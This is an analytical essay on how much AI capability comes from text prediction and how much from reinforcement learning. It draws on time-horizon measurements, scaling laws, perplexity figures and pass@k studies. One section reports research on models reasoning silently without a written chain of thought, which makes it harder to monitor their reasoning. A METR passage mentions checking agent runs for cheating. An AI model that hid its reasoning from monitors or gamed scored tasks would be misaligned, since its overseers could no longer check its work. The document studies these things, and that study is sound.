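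Training on human feedback had therefore added almost nothing to these scores, and it made the model's probabilities less accurate. On a sample of MMLU questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The nearly unchanged exam scores are good evidence that prediction alone had given GPT-4 a wide range of knowledge. But they don't show whether the base model could have carried out a project, because multiple-choice questions require only one short answer at a time.

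The levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues published that year reflect the same difference. They classed AlphaGo as better than nearly all skilled people but only in a narrow field, and ChatGPT as general but at the lowest level, "Emerging".

### An agent trained by prediction

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind agent that learned almost entirely by prediction. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and robot movements into tokens and trained one network of 1.2 billion parameters to continue the sequences. Most of the training data recorded the actions of other agents, many of them trained by reward. With one set of parameters, the network could then play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

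Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human player on 23 Atari games. Its conversation was often shallow or wrong, and it could take in only 1,024 tokens at once. On tasks outside its training data, it generally needed further training on demonstrations.

Gato shows that a system can act in many settings without itself learning from reward. It is weaker evidence that prediction can work without any reward, because the expert agents it copied were trained by reward. In 2022 it covered a wider range of actions than any system trained by reward, though it did few of them outstandingly well and had much less knowledge than GPT-3.

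### Predictors at work in 2023

People connected GPT-3 to tools in 2020, and *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) credits the model with basic reasoning and tool use after only minor effort. The first widely used attempts at independent agents came after GPT-4. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT. A user gave the program a name and some goals. It then ran GPT-4 in a loop with tools, and GPT-4 wrote its thoughts, a plan and a criticism of the plan before each command.

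AutoGPT attracted enormous interest, but it often repeated steps it had already taken or wandered off its task. Benchmarks from later that year measured how poor such agents were:

- WebArena had 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14 per cent, and people completed 78 per cent.
- GAIA asked questions that people find simple but that take several steps of searching and reading. People answered 92 per cent, and GPT-4 with plug-ins that a person had chosen for it answered 15 per cent. AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered 14 per cent of the easiest questions, fewer than 1 per cent of the intermediate ones and none of the hardest.

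In one version of WebArena, where the agent had instructions to stop if a task was impossible, GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the tasks that could be done. It knew how websites work but couldn't reliably judge its own progress. It also did worse because its memory was short and because it carried forward small mistakes that it didn't notice.

GPT-4 at this point had been trained to predict text and then to hold conversations, with very little training to act as an agent. Its failures count against the strongest form of the view that a useful predictor becomes an agent almost at once, because connecting it to tools took days but the resulting agent wasn't much use. Those failures don't show how a much better predictor would have done in the same loop.

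### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has produced the longest record of how agents improved from there. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses, this measures how difficult a task is, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR calculates it as follows:

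1. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
3. It puts the model in a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
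4. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model should then complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is only half an hour, so the usual headline figure describes work that fails as often as it succeeds.

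The estimates in this table for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks. The two oldest estimates come from METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
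| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The faster growth overlaps with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to work through problems before answering.

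In 2026 the models began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its tasks was more than 30 hours long. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

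METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are also estimates.

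### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and for people who failed them. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

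Equal jumps on the scale don't always represent equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that easier range, so part of the steep rise up to early 2025 probably overstates how much agents improved, but the later rise isn't inflated in this way.

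It is less clear whether the trend holds outside tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's November update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. There was still some progress here, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's attempts borderline, while every model's attempts a year earlier had been clearly inadequate.

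Results on ordinary work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that models could complete there 80 per cent of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, but they are extrapolations from the models' scores on another index, so the true gap between METR's tests and office work may be smaller. It is still likely to be large, because METR's tasks are tidy and need no knowledge of a particular company.

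### Agents built on predictors

The strongest systems at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are agents that developers made by applying extensive reinforcement learning to pretrained predictors. These agents have also moved into robot control, where one might have expected specialised systems to keep their lead longest.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from late November in which general language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting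 and details.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 dishwasher episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

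In earlier, undated tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and could not control humanoids without a pretrained controller. They did much better when they supervised such a controller, so results like these depend a good deal on the software between the model and the robot. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) is consistent with the November result. In its index, compiled from several robot benchmarks, language models rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

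The humanoid test is also relevant to Sutton and Javed's objection that a language model stops learning when training ends. The models became more likely to succeed by practising and keeping notes, even though their parameters stayed fixed. Schneider points out that nearly all current agents learn from experience this way. However, no model learned to do the laundry in five practice episodes.

### What the record supports

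In the last column of this table, times for the game-playing agents are the length of a game or episode. Times for language models are METR's horizons, which measure how long a task would take a human, so the two can't be compared directly.

| System | Training | Breadth | Work without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Prediction of human moves, then reward | Go | A game of several hours |
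| OpenAI Five (2019) | Reward | Dota 2, with 17 characters | 45 minutes |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Prediction of human actions, then reward | StarCraft II | A whole game |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Prediction | Most subjects in text, unevenly | About 9 seconds |
| XLand agents (2021) | Reward | Millions of tasks in one simulated world | A few minutes |
| Gato (2022) | Prediction, mostly of other agents' actions | 604 tasks, including games, robotics and text | Short episodes |
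| DreamerV3 (2023) | Reward, with a learned predictive model | Over 150 tasks, one network for each | 30 minutes in Minecraft |
| GPT-4 base model (2023) | Prediction | Exams in most academic subjects | No published figure; 3.5 minutes for the assistant |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Prediction, then extensive reward | Most work on a computer, unevenly | About a working week |

Systems trained only to predict were the first to have useful knowledge across most subjects. GPT-3 had this breadth in a weak form in 2020, and the GPT-4 base model had it in a much stronger form by 2023. No publicly known agent trained from scratch by reward has matched the breadth of either model, although agents trained by reward were the first to work alone for long periods.

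The record also fits Barak's weaker version of the claim, which requires only that most of the ability come from prediction. Every leading agent of 2026 started as a predictor. The share of its ability that still comes from prediction is harder to estimate, because training by reward has grown so much.

Nobody has tested the strong version of the claim, that a system trained only to predict could become generally capable before any agent does. Developers began adding large amounts of reinforcement learning in 2024, when predictors still did badly at long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger predictor than GPT-4 that was not trained as a reasoner, is about the closest anyone has come to scaling up prediction alone since then. The agent-first route hasn't been fairly tested either. After GPT-3, most of the money went into language models, and Silver's company got its funding only in 2026.

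It took two weeks for people to turn GPT-4 into a basic agent by running it in a loop, and nearly two more years to build agents that could do an hour's programming. During that time, predictors had broad abilities while agents were weak. But the predictors, though good at exams and short pieces of writing, were nowhere near able to do most intellectual work by themselves, so this wasn't the period of safe but generally capable tools that some had hoped for.

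## What lower prediction error buys

Developers improved pretraining and reward training side by side, so the historical record can't show how much of an agent's ability came from each. Prediction error offers another way to separate them, because developers measure it on the base model, before any reward training. We can ask whether models that predict better are also more capable, and how much models improve when their prediction error stays the same.

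Companies used to keep most of these measurements private. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a series going back several years.

### From loss to perplexity

Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, with the loss measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token has a perplexity of e^2.0, or about 7.4. If the loss falls to 1.9, the perplexity falls to about 6.7.

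That small gain adds up over many tokens. Over an article of 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the actual text a probability e^100 (about 10^43) times higher. The average doesn't show where the gain came from. The model may have become slightly better at guessing common words, or much better at a few hard ones, such as the results of sums.

The figure also depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-token document is 900 nats, its loss is 0.9 nats per token. If a different tokenizer split the same document into 900 tokens, the same total would come to 1.0 nats per token. The model would look worse even though it predicted the document equally well.

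### What scaling laws predict

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or computing power. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a separate formula for each factor. Each formula applies when the other two factors aren't limiting performance.

| What grows | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling it |
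|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss falls by 5 per cent |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss falls by 6 per cent |
| Computation, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss falls by 3 per cent |

By the first formula, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes a model about twice as large. By the third, halving the loss would take 2^20 times as much computation, or about a million times. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on text from sources other than the training data, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell as the loss on the training text fell, so the improvement carried over to other sources.

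Loss can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Later versions of the law therefore include a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α come from fitting the curve. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and α is 0.05. With no floor, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss to about 1.78. With a floor of 1.5, only the remaining 0.5 can shrink, so the loss would fall only to about 1.95. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions of experiments, because the slope can differ between ranges or set-ups.

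These laws predict a model's loss, but not which skills it will have at that loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied the connection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data. Models with equal loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve.

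This is good evidence that loss reflects ability, at least among models that share their data, tokenizer and design. But Du and colleagues found the thresholds by testing finished models. When OpenAI published its loss figures in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart. So a developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well without knowing what the model will be able to do.

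### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI has relied on loss for years. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by the team behind that model, quotes them as saying that lower test loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible" ways. The team preferred to measure test loss on OpenAI's internal code, which they knew the model hadn't seen in training. Public benchmarks can leak into the training data, so a high score on one may reflect memorization.

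In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued publicly that today's varied methods are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and published the perplexity of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code.

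*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

The period when prediction improved slowly is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. During those years, METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5.

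The timing of progress elsewhere fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time. OpenAI's loss didn't start to fall faster until nearly two years later.

Some of the flatness may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the figures don't allow for that, a real improvement could be missing from them, as in the example of the 900-nat document. The held-out code sample is also small. Toby Ord has objected that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. That would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is, but it wouldn't explain why agents improved so much while the loss hardly moved.

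The effect of the rapid fall in loss since February 2026 is less clear. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's strongest models date from this period. But METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is no shorter than the 89 days it measured earlier for models released since 2024. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that agents began improving seven times as fast when loss did.

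### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is useful for research, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it to decide when developers should slow down. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, summarises them as follows:

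- loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning;
- developers can move the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test;
- a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Only the first two concern loss as a measure of capability. Kaplan supports the first with evidence from models with similar losses. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which estimates a model's general ability from its results on whichever benchmarks it has been tested on, adjusting for their difficulty.

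| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either, by an amount that took OpenAI more than a year at its pace before 2026, and scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's own models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

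*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) illustrates the second drawback with an extreme case. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. Real differences in data and format have smaller effects, but they can still change a model's perplexity without changing what it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so readers can't tell from the figures whose models predict better, but they can compare how quickly the two companies improved.

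Ivanov also made the most systematic attempt to separate better prediction from everything else. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each he measured how well its base model predicted text that was too recent to be in the training data, with a correction for different tokenizers. He then fitted an equation of the form

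score = a − b · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c · (release date)

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in a finished model's score when its base model's perplexity stays the same. It was 6.9 points (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rise at fixed perplexity was 52 per cent as fast (interval 35 to 75 per cent). Measuring perplexity on web pages or on code made little difference, which makes Ord's objection less of a worry, at least for these models.

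The equation describes a correlation, so it doesn't establish that better prediction accounts for the other half. Developers with better base models may also be better at post-training, and some of the effect of that skill would then appear in the equation as an effect of perplexity. The comparison also leaves out the jump from GPT-4o to o1, where reward training made its largest visible difference, because all 19 models had already learned to reason by reward. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily carries over to the leading closed models. Still, a model's perplexity and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores, so prediction error clearly matters even among models with extensive later training.

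### GPT-4.5 as a natural comparison

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, allows a more direct comparison. OpenAI presented it as an example of scaling up unsupervised learning, as opposed to training models to reason. Its team described a convention in which each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times more computation, so GPT-4.5 would have used about ten times as much as GPT-4.

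OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 on example conversations and human feedback, so it wasn't a pure predictor. But GPT-4o had gone through similar stages, so the difference between the two models gives a rough idea of what more pretraining added. The table compares them with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, run at its high setting. The numbers are percentages. The last row comes from ARC Prize and the others from OpenAI's launch material.

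| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 4.5 | 10.3 | 34.5 |

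GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored four times as high in mathematics, so the extra pretraining improved its reasoning as well as its knowledge. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason, beat GPT-4.5 wherever the answer had to be worked out, and did far better in mathematics. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a useful comparison because they need hardly any knowledge. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4.5 solved 10 per cent of the puzzles and o3-mini about a third.

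The comparison goes the other way on facts. o3-mini answered 15 per cent of the short factual questions, fewer than half as many as GPT-4o, because practice at reasoning can't supply a date or name the model never learned. It also did worst on the freelance jobs, though it did best at fixing software faults. OpenAI reported its best internal result for each model on these two programming tests, so differences in set-up may partly explain why o3-mini's ranking differs between them.

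o3-mini also wrote a long chain of thought before answering, while GPT-4.5 mostly answered directly. Part of o3-mini's advantage therefore came from doing more computation per answer, although it needed training by reward to use that computation well. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki described this training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought. If that is right, some of o3-mini's ability was already in its base model, but ordinary prompting didn't bring it out.

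A lower loss may also improve a model's abilities only once later training makes use of it. GPT-5.5, a reasoning model from 2026, is far more capable than GPT-4.5, though according to Mowshowitz the two have about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5's launch scores therefore show how capable it was after light post-training, and further training could have made it much more capable.

### Solving problems without writing out the steps

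Stopping a model from writing out its reasoning gives a better estimate of how much prediction contributes to its ability. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do before producing the next token. Writing intermediate results gives it more passes through the stack. A model that can't write them has to do all its work inside the network, without the long chains of thought that training by reward encourages.

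In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect how well OpenAI's models solve problems without a chain of thought. Finished models did better at this when their base models had lower perplexity, and the ability closely followed improvements in pretraining.

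OpenAI expressed some of these results as time horizons for work done without written reasoning. draganover (2026) combined them with other evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and found a strong correlation across models from different developers. The size of the effect is less well documented. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary of that post written by a language model, estimates 25 minutes for OpenAI's best internal model, with a range of 15 to 50. If that is even roughly right, the model can do far more than look up facts. But 25 minutes is far less than the working week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra, which had tools and could reason in writing, though the tasks were probably different.

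Wang and colleagues found that some changes of architecture also improve this ability. The best-known candidate is the looped transformer, which news reports say OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Raschka (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that such a network passes its internal results through the same block of layers several times. A network with 30 layers that runs the middle ten four times applies 60 layers of computation to each token without any more parameters. This gives it more steps for computing an answer.

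draganover found that models of this kind can do better without written reasoning than their perplexity alone would suggest. Barlark puts GPT-6 Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark. So two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how much they can work out silently. The average loss might hide such a difference if only a small share of tokens requires many steps of working.

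This is better evidence than GPT-4.5's exam scores that prediction is enough, because it concerns reasoning and covers a whole series of models. It isn't a clean test, because the finished models had all been trained further after pretraining, and some of what they learned from reward may help them even when they answer immediately. Base models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation can't show that the lower loss itself caused the improvement.

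### Why no public product tests prediction alone

Companies have little reason to sell the base models underneath their products, because a base model is awkward to use. Even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI didn't train to reason, was an assistant rather than a base model.

Releasing the base models would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. Developers now put text written by earlier models into their training data, which is why Wang and colleagues also studied model-generated data. If those earlier models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a new base model can, by imitating their text, pick up some of what they learned. Its training is still prediction, but part of what it predicts wouldn't exist without reinforcement learning. The same difficulty arose in 2022 with Gato, which learned by copying agents that had been trained by reward.

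A fair test would compare a strong base model, trained only on human text and recorded data, with a version trained by reward. Both would attempt the same long tasks, and the base model would have well-chosen prompts and a good scaffold. OpenAI's comparison of the GPT-4 base model with the finished assistant came close, but it used exam questions, and the assistant hadn't been trained to reason. The 2026 loss figures cover much stronger models, but they measure only how well the base models predict, while the capability scores reported beside them are for the finished products.

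## What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning is a more direct way to separate the effects of the two kinds of training. Scores usually rise on the kind of problem used in reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about why. Some think this training brings out abilities that the base model already had but rarely used, which would mean that most of the ability of today's reasoning models came from prediction. Others think it can create abilities the base model lacked.

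*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects that training can have. Training improves a model's efficiency if the model now more often solves a problem it could already solve. It expands the model's capability if the model can now solve a problem that the earlier version would never have solved, however many times it tried. A rise in accuracy from 30 to 60 per cent could come from either effect, so an ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish them.

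### Training on checkable answers

The clearest public example of this training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. That base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the training, which repeats these steps:

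1. The software picks 32 questions whose answers a program can check, for example in mathematics or programming.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, with its reasoning first and its answer at the end.
3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
4. The software compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same question. It then changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

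The comparison in the last step uses

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 attempts. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all of them have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in about 28 per cent of groups of 16. A model with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never succeed, so it would almost never learn from the question. This is a good reason to doubt that reward training can create an ability from nothing. It could still do so in stages, if practice on easier questions raises the model's chances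 on harder ones.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. On the hardest level of another mathematics test, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The model also began to write much longer solutions and used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often as at the start. Nobody had told it to check its work, but attempts that included checking presumably earned more reward.

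Guo and colleagues credit pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. They conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which hard questions and a reliable checker can bring out. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked solutions. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned part of its reasoning from those models.

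### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether the base model could already solve these problems, researchers let it try many times. The measure they use is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt looks almost useless on a normal test. But its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99 per cent.

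In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and work out how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

Training can raise a model's score on single attempts while lowering its pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of the two problems on a test 2 per cent of the time. Reward training might then raise its success rate on the first to 90 per cent, but make its answers vary so little that it never solves the second. Its average on single attempts would rise from 2 to 45 per cent, and its pass@256 would fall from 99 to 50 per cent.

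### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they used base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For programming and problems with pictures, most of the starting models already had some training as assistants.

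The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up between tens and hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. A smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

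Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection and on a separate test called MATH500. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
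| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

They conclude that this kind of training makes models better at finding solutions they could already find, and narrows the range of problems they can solve. The first conclusion has stronger support than the second. When they tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three beat it on the new problems, though none by more than 1.2 percentage points. The trained models' large advantage clearly disappears with many attempts, but they don't always fall behind the base model.

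In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reward training raised its score from 10 to 20 per cent with one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 per cent and the trained version 61.4 per cent.

In distillation, a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Unlike reward training, further training on prediction extended the range of problems a model could solve in this experiment. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to write those solutions partly through reward.

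### Lucky answers and missed successes

A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model solved the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64 per cent chance in 1,024 attempts. Real models guess better than that, because they can often rule out most of the numbers.

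Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain their results. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model sometimes guessed the answer without any reasoning, and found the same pattern in the other 18. They also read the base model's solutions to the seven AIME problems it got right less than 5 per cent of the time. One was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one properly reasoned solution. On an easier test of school mathematics, 24 of 25 such problems did. The base model also caught up in programming, where the results are harder to explain by luck because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

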